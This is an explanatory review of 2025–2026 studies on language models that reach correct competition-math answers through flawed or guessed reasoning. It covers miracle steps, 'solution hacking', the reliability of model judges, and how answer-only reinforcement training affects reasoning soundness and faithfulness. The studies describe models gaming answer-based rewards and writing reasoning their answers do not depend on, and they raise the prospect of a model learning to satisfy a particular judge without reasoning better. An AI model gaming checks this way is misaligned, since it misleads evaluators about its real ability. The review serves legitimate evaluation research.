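Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, collected solutions to 146 competition problems from two models trained on final answers, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. The problems came from the preliminary round of the China Mathematical Olympiad, the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and OpenMathReasoning, a collection Nvidia assembled from an online forum for competition mathematics. After an automatic check of the final answers, mathematics graduate students with competition experience graded the reasoning. Three different graders reviewed each solution in turn, and it passed only if every step followed from the problem and earlier steps.

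The models gave the right answer to 80.1% of the problems but a sound solution to only 39.7%.

| Source | Problems | Correct answers | Correct with sound reasoning | Unsound share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, preliminary round | 59 | 52 | 28 | 46% |
| OpenMathReasoning | 56 | 52 | 30 | 42% |
| IMO | 31 | 13 | 0 | 100% |
| All | 146 | 117 | 58 | 50% |

Guo and colleagues also warn that 57.7% of the OpenMathReasoning solutions contain flaws, but in their table that figure is the percentage of correct answers with sound reasoning.

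Some of the flaws are glaring. In one problem, the bisector of angle $A$ in a triangle $ABC$ meets $BC$ at $D$, and $E$ is the foot of the perpendicular from $B$ to $AD$. Given that $AB = 5$, $BE = 4$ and $AE = 3$, the task is to evaluate $\frac{AC+AB}{AC-AB}\cdot ED$, which equals 3. The model placed $C$ on the line $AD$, which is impossible in a triangle. From this it derived the expression $\frac{5(x-3)}{x-5}$, where $x$ is the length of $AC$, and then wrote that this equals 3, which is true only if $x = 0$.

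Other solutions contained much smaller errors. In one problem, an intelligence station picks each week's password at random from the three it did not use the week before. It used password A in week 1, and the model had to find the probability that it uses A in week 7. The model set up the correct recurrence, $P_{n+1} = \frac{1}{3}(1-P_n)$, and worked through the weeks to the correct answer, 61/243. It then checked the answer with a general formula and made two sign errors that cancelled out. The graders counted the solution as flawed, although the main calculation was enough to establish the answer.

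Missing arguments are a third kind of failure, and they help explain the zero on IMO problems. One of these problems asks which composite numbers have a certain property involving their divisors. The model showed that powers of primes have this property, ruled out products of two different primes, and wrote that similar contradictions arise for all other numbers. The last claim is true, but the model omitted its proof, which is most of the problem.

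Some arguments missing from the graded solutions may appear in the models' working, which the dataset stores separately. The solutions had five steps on average, while R1 and QwQ-32B usually produce much longer working before they present a solution.

A larger study of IMO-level problems supports the same conclusion. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that Mahdavi and colleagues manually examined models' solutions to 455 problems from IMO shortlists. Among solutions with the right final answer, 12.5% of those from OpenAI's o1 and 14.3% of those from o3-mini were fully correct. None from o1-mini, R1 or Gemini 2.0 were. Both studies show what models could do in early 2025.

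### How flawed reasoning reaches the right answer

*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines how a model can reach correct answers through unsound reasoning. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 on final answers alone, then sampled four responses to each of 170 questions from the 2024 AIME, MATH-500, AMC23 and OlympiadBench. Four annotators looked for unsound reasoning in the solutions with correct answers and sorted the unsound solutions into six types. The Association for Computational Linguistics published the paper in July 2026 with Yuan as first author (Yuan, Mang and colleagues, 2026).

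| Type | What the model does | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by $x$, for example, without checking that $x$ is not zero, and gets away with it | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Uses an invalid method that happens to give the right number | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | Tests a few cases and declares a general rule, which is true | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Jumps from confused or invalid working to the correct result | 21 |
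| Unverified assumptions | Assumes, for example, that a triangle is equilateral, which turns out to be the case that matters | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Makes an error that does not affect the final answer | 15 |

A geometry question shows how a wrong method can reach the right answer by coincidence. A process reflects a point in the $x$-axis, moves it up 2 units and reflects it in the $y$-axis, so it takes $(x, y)$ to $(-x,\, 2-y)$. The task is to find where a point started if six applications leave it at $(-7, -1)$. Applying the process twice returns any point to its original position, because $2-(2-y) = y$. Six applications therefore do the same, and the answer is $(-7, -1)$.

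The model's solution used none of this. It worked backwards but counted each of the three movements as a whole application, so it undid two applications instead of six. It still reached $(-7, -1)$ because two is also an even number. If the process had shifted points steadily to the right, the same miscounting would have given the wrong starting point.

Miracle steps are harder to explain. One problem is to find all pairs of functions on the positive integers that satisfy a complicated equation. The model tried two pairs and rejected both. It then wrote down the correct pair, $f(n) = n$ and $g(n) = 1$, without showing where it came from. It miscalculated $f(f(n))$ as $n^2$, checked the pair only at $n = 1$, and declared it the only solution.

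Mang and colleagues tested whether the model could produce the answer before doing any reasoning by making it respond with only a final answer. They used beam search, which keeps the most probable partial answers at each step, to list its 64 leading candidates. The list contained the correct answer for 33% to 73% of the problems, depending on the test. For comparison, 64 different whole numbers chosen at random would include the answer to an AIME question 6.4% of the time. The list contained the correct answer for 83% of the problems where the model had taken a miracle step, and for 63% of those where its solution was unsound in other ways.

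The model therefore often had some access to the answer without written reasoning. Mang and colleagues think memorised text from its original training probably contributes, but they describe the link as a correlation and do not rule out educated guessing. The comparison may cover only the 21 miracle-step cases in the table, in which case the 20-point difference is about four cases. An answer ranked 60th on the list is also far from one the model was about to give. Answer-only training strengthens the shortcut, whatever its source, if the shortcut succeeds more often than the model's average attempt.

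### What happens with stronger models

Mang and colleagues also tested four models stronger than the small 4-billion-parameter model, using 32 questions they had selected to be hard. The small model had reached the right answer to each question at least once in 32 attempts, but never by sound reasoning. Human annotators graded one response per question from each stronger model.

| Model | Correct answers | Unsound among them |
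|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29 | 4 (14%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 (30%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26 | 11 (42%) |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 (48%) |

Every question was on the list because it had led to unsound solutions before, so these percentages do not estimate how often the four models reason unsoundly in general. They do show that a stronger model can solve most of the same questions properly. The annotators sometimes found o4-mini's explanations difficult to judge because they were so brief.

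Some of the gaps were small. One question describes a triangular array of numbers in which each inner entry is one more than the sum of the two above it, and asks for the last digit of the sum of row 2023. Gemini and Claude worked out the early rows, found that a quantity they were tracking had the same value at rows 1 and 21, and claimed without proof that it repeats. If the quantity was the last digit of the row sum, the claim is true and has a short proof. The sum of row $n$ is twice the previous sum plus $n-2$, so its last digit depends only on the last digits of the previous sum and of $n$. Both recur at row 21, so the last digits of the row sums repeat from there. Omitting this proof leaves a real gap, but a much smaller one than placing the corner of a triangle on the wrong line.

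In a more recent and much larger study, *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) collected 3,528 solutions by eleven models to difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The hardest problems came from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions on which leading models still made many mistakes.

Ren and colleagues look for correct answers reached through a shortcut that replaces the ability the problem is meant to test, which they call solution hacking. They ask whether the shortcut replaces an essential step, whether it avoids the intended ability or exercises it in another way, and whether the reasoning establishes the answer or only shows that a candidate fits some of the conditions. Whether a technique is legitimate can depend on how it is used. For example, trying possible roots of an equation is legitimate if the search covers every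 possibility, but not if it stops at the first number that fits one condition.

For example, one model had to find the longest closed tour through 1,038 equally spaced points on a circle. It stated a formula as a known result, checked it for 4, 6 and 8 points, and substituted 1,038. It gave no argument that a longer tour was impossible.

A panel of three models judged the solutions without seeing the reference answers. The hack rate rose steeply with difficulty.

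| Problems | All three subjects | Mathematics alone |
|---|---|---|
| Easy: textbook problems and the two lowest levels of MATH-500 | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| Olympiad level | 28.3% | 38.3% |
| HLE | 37.4% | 41.3% |

These rates count every solution, including those with wrong answers, because the panel did not know which answers were right. The proportion of credited answers that were hacks is more relevant to test scores. On the olympiad and HLE problems together, it ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, an older model that Ren and colleagues included as a deliberately weak reference. The next highest was 28.8%, for DeepSeek-V3.2.

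Excluding hacks would change the ranking of the models. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 48.1%, but only 38.0% of its solutions were both correct and free of hacks. Kimi K3 would rank first with 41.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro would rise from fifth to second with 40.4%. However, Gemini's low hack rate may be partly due to the judging procedure. No model judged its own work, so Gemini's solutions had only two judges, and a solution counted as a hack only if both flagged it. Solutions from GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3 had three judges, and flags from any two were enough.

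To compare successive versions of a model more fairly, Ren and colleagues used one outside judge for each family, on 289 problems. The hacking rate fell from 49.5% for GPT-5.1 to 37.0% for GPT-5.4, and from 20.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 13.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Opus, it fell from 50.3% in version 4.5 to 20.4% in version 4.7, then rose to 35.2% in version 4.8, which was also less accurate. The families had different judges, so the figures are comparable only within a family.

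### When is a shortcut a flaw?

The hack rate would be a poor measure of unsound reasoning if many of the shortcuts were valid, and an example from Ren and colleagues raises this possibility. The problem gives a 32-digit number that is the product of six consecutive primes and asks for the primes. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied candidates together until the product matched.

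This reasoning is sound because a whole number has only one factorisation into primes. If the six numbers are prime and their product is right, they must be the answer. Ren and colleagues class the solution as a hack because the search replaces a number-theoretic derivation and, in their view, confirms only that the candidate fits. The problem's author may have wanted to test a different ability, in which case the correct answer is poor evidence of it.

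It is unclear how often this objection applies, but it probably does not explain most of the mathematics figures. The panel classified 9.1% of the mathematics hacks as numerical search and 7.2% as enumeration. Guessed formulas made up 44.0% and guessed answers 24.7%, and these more often leave the answer without support. These percentages are rough, because an earlier version of the judge matched the experts' label for the type of shortcut in only about half of the cases where both found a shortcut.

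A solution can also contain a false step without being a hack. Ren and colleagues ran a separate program that looks for errors step by step. Among solutions with correct final answers, it flagged 53.0% of the 117 that had counted as free of hacks and found nothing wrong in 14.7% of the 109 that had counted as hacks. The two checks can disagree because a numerical search may count as a hack even if every step is right, and a proper derivation may include a slip that doesn't affect the answer. The password solution, with its two cancelling sign errors, would fail the step-by-step check but pass the test for hacking.

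Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, used a different standard for errors. They collected solutions to 79 HLE physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and looked for the first false claim in each. They did not count omitted proofs or plausible but unsupported claims as errors. By this standard, 24 of the 154 solutions with correct answers (16%) were flawed. The labels came from physicists and from a debate between two language models, and the lead author settled the disagreements, including those over 16 of the 24 flawed solutions.

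The 16% is well below the 50% that Guo and colleagues reported, but the difference can't be attributed to progress alone, because the lower figure comes from a more lenient definition and a different subject as well as newer models. The lenient definition suits someone who wants to know whether a model makes false claims, but a mathematician who wants a proof would also have to count omissions.

### How reliable are the judges?

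Even experts given a written definition disagree about which solutions fit it, and the larger studies rely on models to apply one. Ren and colleagues compared their panel's labels with those of 21 specialists with doctorates, who judged 300 solutions without knowing which model had written them. Each solution was labelled by one specialist, who later reviewed the decision. The panel agreed with the specialists 75.4% of the time. It missed 39% of the hacks they had identified and flagged 17% of the solutions they had accepted.

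Ren and colleagues conclude that their hack rates are lower bounds, but that depends on how common hacks are. If those two error rates held everywhere, the panel would miss more hacks than it falsely flagged only when more than about 30% of solutions were hacks. Below that share, it would overestimate the hack rate.

The 17% may be too high for ordinary solutions, though, because the test sample deliberately included extra solutions that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. When Ren and colleagues corrected that earlier judge's results for how they had drawn the sample, the estimate for the three strongest models in mathematics rose from 31% to about 37%, so the reported rates on hard mathematics problems may well be too low. A figure as small as Gemini's 8.2% is less reliable, because a modest number of false alarms could account for much of it.

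The judge in the miracle-steps study erred in the other direction, rejecting too many solutions. Mang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to extend their human grading and checked it against human grades on 859 correct answers, from the model trained on final answers and a second model rewarded for its reasoning. Gemini missed only 9 of the 304 solutions that the annotators had found unsound, but it flagged 93 of the 555 that they had accepted. Overall, it rejected 45% of the correct answers, while the annotators rejected 35%.

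Model judges are especially likely to miss bad reasoning when the answer is right. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) had models grade solutions from 0 to 3. They almost never gave full marks when both the answer and the reasoning were wrong. When the reasoning was invalid but the answer was correct, o1 gave full marks to 74.8% of the solutions, and the newer models did so less often, GPT-5 for 48.4% and Claude Fable 5 for 16.6%.

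Showing the judge the correct answer doesn't solve this. Yeadon and colleagues gave eight models the physics solutions with and without a trusted reference answer. With the reference, the models caught 30 percentage points more of the errors in solutions with wrong final answers. In solutions that contained an error but had correct final answers, they caught no more than before, and possibly fewer. Much of what looked like checking the argument was therefore comparing its final answer with the reference.

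### What happens when models may not take shortcuts

If models earn part of their score through shortcuts, forbidding shortcuts should lower it. Ren and colleagues tested this by giving three of the models stricter instructions on 1,008 attempts at olympiad and HLE problems. The instructions allowed a model to say that it could not complete a rigorous derivation. One version, the guardrail, explained that only answers that followed necessarily from the reasoning would earn credit, but permitted an exhaustive search where that was the proper method. The strictest version required the model to name its method before starting and mark each key step as derived or guessed.

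The results for mathematics were:

| Instructions | Correct | Correct and free of hacks | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 52.8% | 41.8% | 0% |
| Guardrail | 51.5% | 44.6% | 15.0% |
| Strictest | 44.0% | 40.6% | 27.7% |

Under the strictest instructions, the score fell by 8.8 points, but the share of solutions that were correct and free of hacks fell by only 1.2 points. Hacks made up 21% of credited answers under the standard instructions and 8% under the strictest. Most of the lost score therefore came from answers the judge already considered hacks. The models also seem to have detected some of their own guesses, since they often declined to answer when given the option.

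Ren and colleagues argue that if the shortcuts had concealed real ability, forbidding them would have produced more proper derivations. Across all three subjects combined, the share of solutions that were correct and free of hacks barely changed with the guardrail, from 34.7% to 35.1%, and fell to 31.3% with the strictest instructions. In mathematics, however, the guardrail raised this share by nearly three points, and another version of the instructions raised it from 51.9% to 56.2% on olympiad problems alone. A model may therefore guess on problems it could solve properly because its instructions don't ask for a proper derivation.

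The strictest instructions also lowered Claude Opus 4.7's share of correct solutions without hacks from 41.2% to 33.0% across the three subjects, so it was declining problems it could have solved properly. A user who needed only the right answer and could check it another way would also have been worse off. The instructions and the judge both draw on the same expert labels, so a model could lower its hack rate by presenting its work in a way the judge scores well, without reasoning any better.

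### Why hard problems have more unsupported answers

The studies define unsupported answers differently, but in all of them such answers are rarest on easy problems and common on hard ones. In the human labels that Mang and colleagues collected, 14% of correct answers on MATH-500 were unsound, compared with 41% on AIME, 45% on AMC23 and 53% on OlympiadBench. Guo and colleagues found 46% on the Chinese preliminary round and 100% on the IMO. Ren and colleagues' hack rate in mathematics rose from 0.5% to over 38%.

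The hack rate does not always rise with difficulty. The AMC is easier than the AIME but had a slightly higher rate. PHYBench, a very difficult set of physics problems that Ren and colleagues used, had a hack rate of only 16%, compared with 42% for the mathematics questions in HLE. PHYBench asks for formulas, which are harder to guess and check than whole numbers. Ren and colleagues suggest that this may matter, but they do not call it the cause.

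*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports flawed reasoning in 44% to 63% of the correct answers that three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters gave to GSM8K's grade-school problems, which appears to contradict the pattern. These rates are two to three times the 19.8% that DeepMind's human raters found on the same kind of problem in 2022. Part of the difference could come from the scoring, since the 2026 paper used an automated score with a cut-off. But the rate probably depends on how hard a problem is for the particular model, and a problem that is easy for a leading model can be hard for a small one. The 32 selected questions fit this explanation, because the small model never solved them soundly, while GPT-5 usually did.

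Simple arithmetic would produce the same pattern. In the earlier example of a hard question, where 5% of responses were sound, 54% of the right answers came from unsound reasoning. If 95% of responses were sound, as on an easy question, and sound and unsound responses each succeeded at the same rate as before, about 0.3% of the right answers would come from unsound reasoning.

This would happen with any model that sometimes guesses correctly, so high rates on hard problems are not evidence that answer-only reward caused the flaws. Guo and colleagues attribute their results to reward hacking, but they graded only the finished models, not the base models those were trained from. Ren and colleagues conjecture that training on final answers makes guessing worthwhile, but the highest rate they found was for GPT-4.1, which OpenAI does not class as a reasoning model. Mang and colleagues compared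 two kinds of reward, which can show whether one leaves more flaws than the other but not whether either made the model worse than it was before training. Showing that would require grading the same model's reasoning before and after training.

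## Does answer-only training make the reasoning better or worse?

Researchers have compared models before and after answer-only training, and have also compared copies of one model trained with different rewards. Some found that answer-only training narrows the range of problems a model can solve, some that it makes the reasoning sounder, and others that the model often stops relying on its written reasoning. The studies measured different things on different tasks, and their results are compatible. In competition mathematics, limited evidence suggests that answer-only training makes reasoning sounder on average but leaves many flaws.

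### More right answers on the first try, fewer problems within reach

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their trained versions by pass@k. For mathematics, they mainly used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Other researchers had trained these models with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH, rewarding only correctness. Yue, Chen and colleagues sampled up to 1,024 responses per question.

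The trained models were ahead at $k=1$, but their base models overtook them on all six mathematics tests as $k$ grew. On Minerva, a test that includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at $k=128$. On the 2024 AIME, a model trained with a stronger recipe started nearly 30 points ahead of its base model but still fell behind as $k$ grew.

Yue and colleagues also ran their own training on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level collection, and tested the model on 821 others.

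| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The two columns can move in opposite directions because a question that the base model answers correctly once in fifty attempts adds almost nothing to pass@1 but counts nearly in full at $k=256$. If training makes the model stop solving that question, pass@256 falls even as the average score rises.

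The first 150 training steps raised pass@1 by 15 points and lowered pass@256 by less than one point. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by only 3 points and lowered pass@256 by more than 4. Over those later steps, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, which means that much of the later improvement did not carry over to other problems.

Yue and colleagues conclude that current methods make a model find its existing solutions more often but do not teach it new ones. On the 2024 AIME, a trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 19 of the 30 questions at least once, and all 19 were among the 23 that its base model had solved. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's responses on two AIME questions. By contrast, a model of the same size trained to imitate R1's written solutions beat its base model at every $k$.

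Yue and colleagues' paper was a runner-up for best paper at the NeurIPS conference, but others have since disputed its conclusion. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), for example, argues that training with a curriculum, which controls the order of the problems, can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model.

The pass@k results don't show whether the reasoning became sounder, because pass@k counts only final answers. Yue and colleagues also read solutions to the hardest questions, those a model got right less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such questions, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On the AIME, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, leaving out one base-model question that was too ambiguous to judge. This shows that the base model's rare correct answers were mostly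 not just luck. It doesn't show whether training raised or lowered the proportion of sound solutions, because a question counted if it had at least one.

It also depends on what a reader accepts as sound. One AIME question describes 900 residents of a town, of whom 195 own a diamond ring, 367 a set of golf clubs, 562 a garden spade and all 900 a bag of candy hearts. Exactly two of these things belong to each of 437 residents, and exactly three to each of 234. The task is to find $X$, the number who own all four. Counting everything owned and removing the repeats gives

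$$900 = (195+367+562+900) - 437 - 2\times 234 - 3X,$$

so $X = 73$. The base model reached this equation after several failed attempts. It then added the four ownership figures to 1,924 when the sum is 2,024, and added 437 and 468 to 805 when the sum is 905. The two errors cancelled, and it got 73. Yue and colleagues present the response as an example of correct reasoning. The method is indeed right, but a grader who required every step to be correct would reject it.

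### What happens when only sound solutions count

When $k$ is large, a model can get a high pass@$k$ by luck. An AIME answer is one of a thousand whole numbers, so random guessing would give a pass@1 of 0.1% and a pass@1024 of 64%. To address this objection, Yue and colleagues removed 12 of the 30 AIME questions because the base model could occasionally answer them without any working. The curves for the other 18 looked much the same.

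Wen and colleagues, whose theorem predicts that GRPO favours sound reasoning on average, dealt with guessing by changing what counts as a success. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, requires the written reasoning to be correct as well as the answer. If $D$ of $G$ responses meet both conditions, then

$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1 - \binom{G-D}{K} \Big/ \binom{G}{K},$$

which is the usual pass@k formula with $D$ in place of the number of right answers.

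They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after answer-only training on 17,000 mathematics problems with whole-number answers. When they scored only the final answers, the base model caught up with the trained one as $K$ grew, as Yue and colleagues had also found. Requiring the reasoning to be correct as well changed this result on the AIME but had much less effect on the other tests.

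| Test | Largest $K$ | Result when the reasoning must also be correct |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 1,024 | Trained model ahead at every $K$, with an especially wide gap |
| AIME 2024 | 1,024 | Trained model ahead at every $K$ |
| AMC23 | 1,024 | Much less difference; the base model can solve the problems in enough attempts |
| MATH-500 | 128 | The same as on AMC23 |
| Minerva | 128 | No improvement from training |

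The 2025 AIME is the most informative of these tests because it took place after the base model's training data ended. On AMC23 and MATH-500, Wen and colleagues could not tell whether the base model worked the problems out or remembered them. They attribute the Minerva result to differences between the training set and Minerva's physics problems and free-form answers.

The stricter count rejects, for example, a solution in which the base model reached the right answer through two mistakes. The problem concerns rhombuses whose corners lie on the hyperbola $x^2/20 - y^2/24 = 1$ and whose diagonals cross at the origin. The task is to find the greatest number that is less than $BD^2$, the square of one diagonal, for every such rhombus. The answer is 480. The model first claimed that the rhombus must be a square, which is false. It then placed a corner at $(a/2, a/2)$, where $a$ is the length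 of the diagonal, and solved for $a^2 = 480$. That corner is too far from the origin, even for a square. The correct value for a square is 960, and the second mistake halved it, which gave the right answer by coincidence.

Mang and colleagues' answer-only model also scored much lower when they required sound reasoning. Its score under this stricter requirement seemed to level off as the number of attempts approached 64, while its ordinary score kept improving.

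Wen and colleagues found this broader reach in mathematics in only one pair of models. The second pair they tested started from a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on R1's solutions. Further answer-only training raised its pass@1, but at large $K$ the models before and after this training scored about the same, even when the reasoning had to be correct. Wen and colleagues suspect that the model had already learned most of what it could from this reward by imitating R1.

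Guessing also cannot explain every case where a base model catches up. A program that must pass a set of tests is almost impossible to guess, yet Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming as in mathematics. Wen and colleagues found lasting gains in programming with other models, so the training recipe and the starting model probably both matter.

### How far to trust the judge

Wen and colleagues had too many solutions to grade by hand, so they had a small model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, judge the reasoning in each one three times. They scored the models under three rules, accepting a solution if at least one, most or all of its verdicts were favourable.

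Requiring all three verdicts would make mistaken approvals rare if the judge's errors were independent. A judge that passes a flawed solution one time in five would then pass the same solution three times in under 1% of cases. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because the same model reads the same solution under the same instructions each time and may well miss the same gap.

Even rare approvals of flawed solutions matter at large $K$, because one accepted solution is enough. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts 1% of flawed solutions. If the base model gets a question right 5 times in 1,024 attempts, always through flawed reasoning, the chance that at least one solution passes is about 5%. For a trained model with 500 right answers, all reached through equally flawed reasoning, the chance is about 99%. The model with more right answers therefore tends to score higher, even if its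 reasoning is no better.

Wen and colleagues' manual checks focused on questions with few correct answers and no solution that the judge approved. These checks test whether the judge rejected sound reasoning, which would mainly lower the base model's score. They do less to rule out that the judge accepted flawed reasoning from the trained model. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the model may instead have learned to write reasoning in which this particular judge finds no errors. However, the judge's verdicts were not part of the reward, so training did not directly encourage the model to mislead it.

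In a test that needed no judge, they also trained fresh copies of the base model to imitate solutions from different stages of reinforcement learning, then measured the copies' accuracy on the AIME. Copies trained on solutions from later stages were more accurate, and the copy trained on solutions from the finished model, DAPO-Qwen-32B, was about as accurate as that model. Later solutions were better training data even when the judge had found errors in them.

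The reasoning had clearly become more useful, but that does not mean it was sound. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), a study of grade-school mathematics, training on clean written reasoning substantially improved accuracy on unfamiliar problems, yet models could still reach correct answers through invalid reasoning.

Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training to see when the improvement happened, and had the judge assess responses along the way. Their run reached about 44% on the 2024 AIME, short of the 50% the recipe's developers had reported. The share of right answers with correct reasoning began to rise within the first 20 steps. On hard questions, which the base model had failed in all 64 attempts, accuracy rose faster than this share did.

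By step 400, the model answered many training questions correctly almost every time. On those questions, the median share of right answers with correct reasoning was still only about 0.7. The reward could do little more to improve that reasoning, because GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers that are all correct. Ding and colleagues found a similar share of flawed reasoning at the end of their own run, but in that run the share had hardly changed during training.

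### Does the model use what it writes?

A model's written solution can be sound even if it didn't produce the answer, because the model might arrive at an answer as soon as it processes the question and write the working afterwards. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) introduces two measures of how the answer and the written reasoning are connected.

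Causal importance tests whether cutting the reasoning short changes the answer. Let the reasoning have $T$ tokens, and let $p_k$ be the probability that the model gives its final answer when it must respond after only the first $k$. Then

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}\big(\text{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\text{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big).$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here each distribution covers two outcomes, giving that answer and not giving it. If $p_k$ is 0.95 throughout, CIR is 0, and the model did not need its reasoning. If $p_k$ is 0.05 for the first half of the reasoning and 0.95 for the rest, CIR is about 0.36 with base-2 logarithms.

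Sufficiency tests whether a reader can recover the answer from the reasoning alone. Yu and colleagues delete the answer from the text and give the rest to another model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. The score is 1 if the model reaches the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. The test is lenient because a reader can often fill in missing steps.

Neither measure requires the reasoning to be sound. The shortcut based on Flora's average jump could score well on both, because it leads a reader to the answer and a model might depend on it.

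Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model that could already follow instructions, separately on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym. Some tasks were mathematical, such as geometry and multiplying polynomials, while others included sorting words, rotating matrices and solving small sudokus. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. At the end of training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, so the model had effectively chosen its answer before it began to write. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. Where accuracy rose less, sufficiency fell on 63% of tasks.

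In an extreme case, a model from another family, Llama 3.2-3B, learned to write only "reasoning process here", a placeholder from its instructions, before answering a number puzzle.

To test whether the reasoning helped, Yu and colleagues trained a second set of models with the same reward but made them answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, these models scored 5 points higher on average than those that wrote out their reasoning. On tasks where at least one measure had ended higher, the models that wrote out their reasoning scored 18 points higher. Low scores on both measures therefore identified tasks where the model gained nothing from writing out its reasoning.

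The results differed on the hardest level of MATH, where causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51, sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42 and accuracy from 11% to 56%. That 45-point gain in accuracy shows that the 50-point mark from the other tasks isn't a strict threshold. Model size also mattered. Sufficiency generally rose in a 7-billion-parameter model, but causal importance and sufficiency both ended low on most tasks in a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

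### Two ways to restore the link

Yu and colleagues then picked eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero, none of them mathematical in the usual sense. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model to imitate step-by-step reasoning by OpenAI's o3-mini, with the final answers left out. Without this preparation, causal importance ended at about 0.05 and sufficiency below 0.1. Training on two to eight examples raised them to roughly 0.2 and 0.5, and 512 examples raised them to about 0.4 and 0.75. Accuracy also rose from about 30% to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets of examples, but part of that gain may have come from the small model learning methods it lacked from the stronger model's solutions.

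The other remedy needed no expert solutions. Yu and colleagues added one of the two measures to the reward:

$$r = r_{\text{answer}} + \alpha\,\text{SR} \qquad \text{or} \qquad r = r_{\text{answer}} + \beta\,\text{CIR},$$

where SR is sufficiency. Either addition generally raised both measures while accuracy stayed about the same. Where the model could hardly solve a task to begin with, the extra reward did not reliably help it find the answer.

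A model could earn the sufficiency reward just by repeating the question in its reasoning, because the reader would then have the question even when it was not given separately. Yu and colleagues therefore scored the same reasoning again after removing any paraphrase of the question, and the gains remained. Rewarding one measure also raised the other, which is reassuring because the model had no direct incentive to improve it. A separate check found more concrete steps and explicit calculations, but did not establish whether those steps were correct.

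### Experiments that change only the reward

Comparing a model before and after training doesn't separate the effect of the reward from the effects of everything else about the training. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) varied the reward and kept the other settings fixed. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on GSM8K with GRPO. They compared answer-only reward with a reward based on the proportion of steps whose results matched those in a reference solution, with a penalty for solutions that ran much too long.

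| Reward | Accuracy, 1,319 questions | Valid reasoning, 45 questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 33.1% | 56% |
| Answer only | 53.8% | 40% |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% |
| Steps 90%, answer 10% | 61.1% | 60% |

Answer-only training appears to have made the reasoning worse, but the drop from 56% to 40% is only seven questions and could easily be chance. The larger gap between the last two rows is less likely to be chance. The model rewarded for steps alone had the most accurate answers of the four but the least valid reasoning, which conflicts with Palandye and colleagues' conclusion that rewarding steps improves the reasoning. It wrote far too many steps, some of which contradicted each other. Adding a small reward for the answer prevented most of this.

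*Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) compared a small model's reasoning on the same problems before and after answer-only training. It reports fewer errors in individual steps after training, with the largest improvement on problems that only the trained model could solve. But fewer such errors did not guarantee a valid solution, because a solution can add up the wrong quantities even when every calculation is correct.

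The clearest evidence of a decline comes from chess, where an engine can check a model's intermediate claims exactly. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) found that answer-only training improved the choice of moves but made the reasoning less accurate. Errors in the model's stated chances of winning rose by up to 112%, and the internal consistency of its reasoning fell by up to 69%. Adding rewards for the intermediate claims reversed the damage without reducing move accuracy. The size of the decline may not carry over to mathematics, because a wrong calculation usually makes the answer wrong, whereas a wrong estimate of the winning chances need not lead to a bad move.

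### Why the findings are compatible

A hypothetical model tested on two questions can show all these effects at once. Before training, it answers question A correctly in 10% of attempts, including 4% with sound reasoning, and question B in 2%. After training, it answers A correctly in 95% of attempts, including 70% with sound reasoning, and never solves B. Its average pass@1 rises from 6% to 47.5%, and the share of its correct answers to A that have sound reasoning rises from 40% to 74%, but its pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%. If it has also learned to choose its answer to A before writing anything, the causal importance of its written reasoning falls too, even though most of its solutions to A are now sound.

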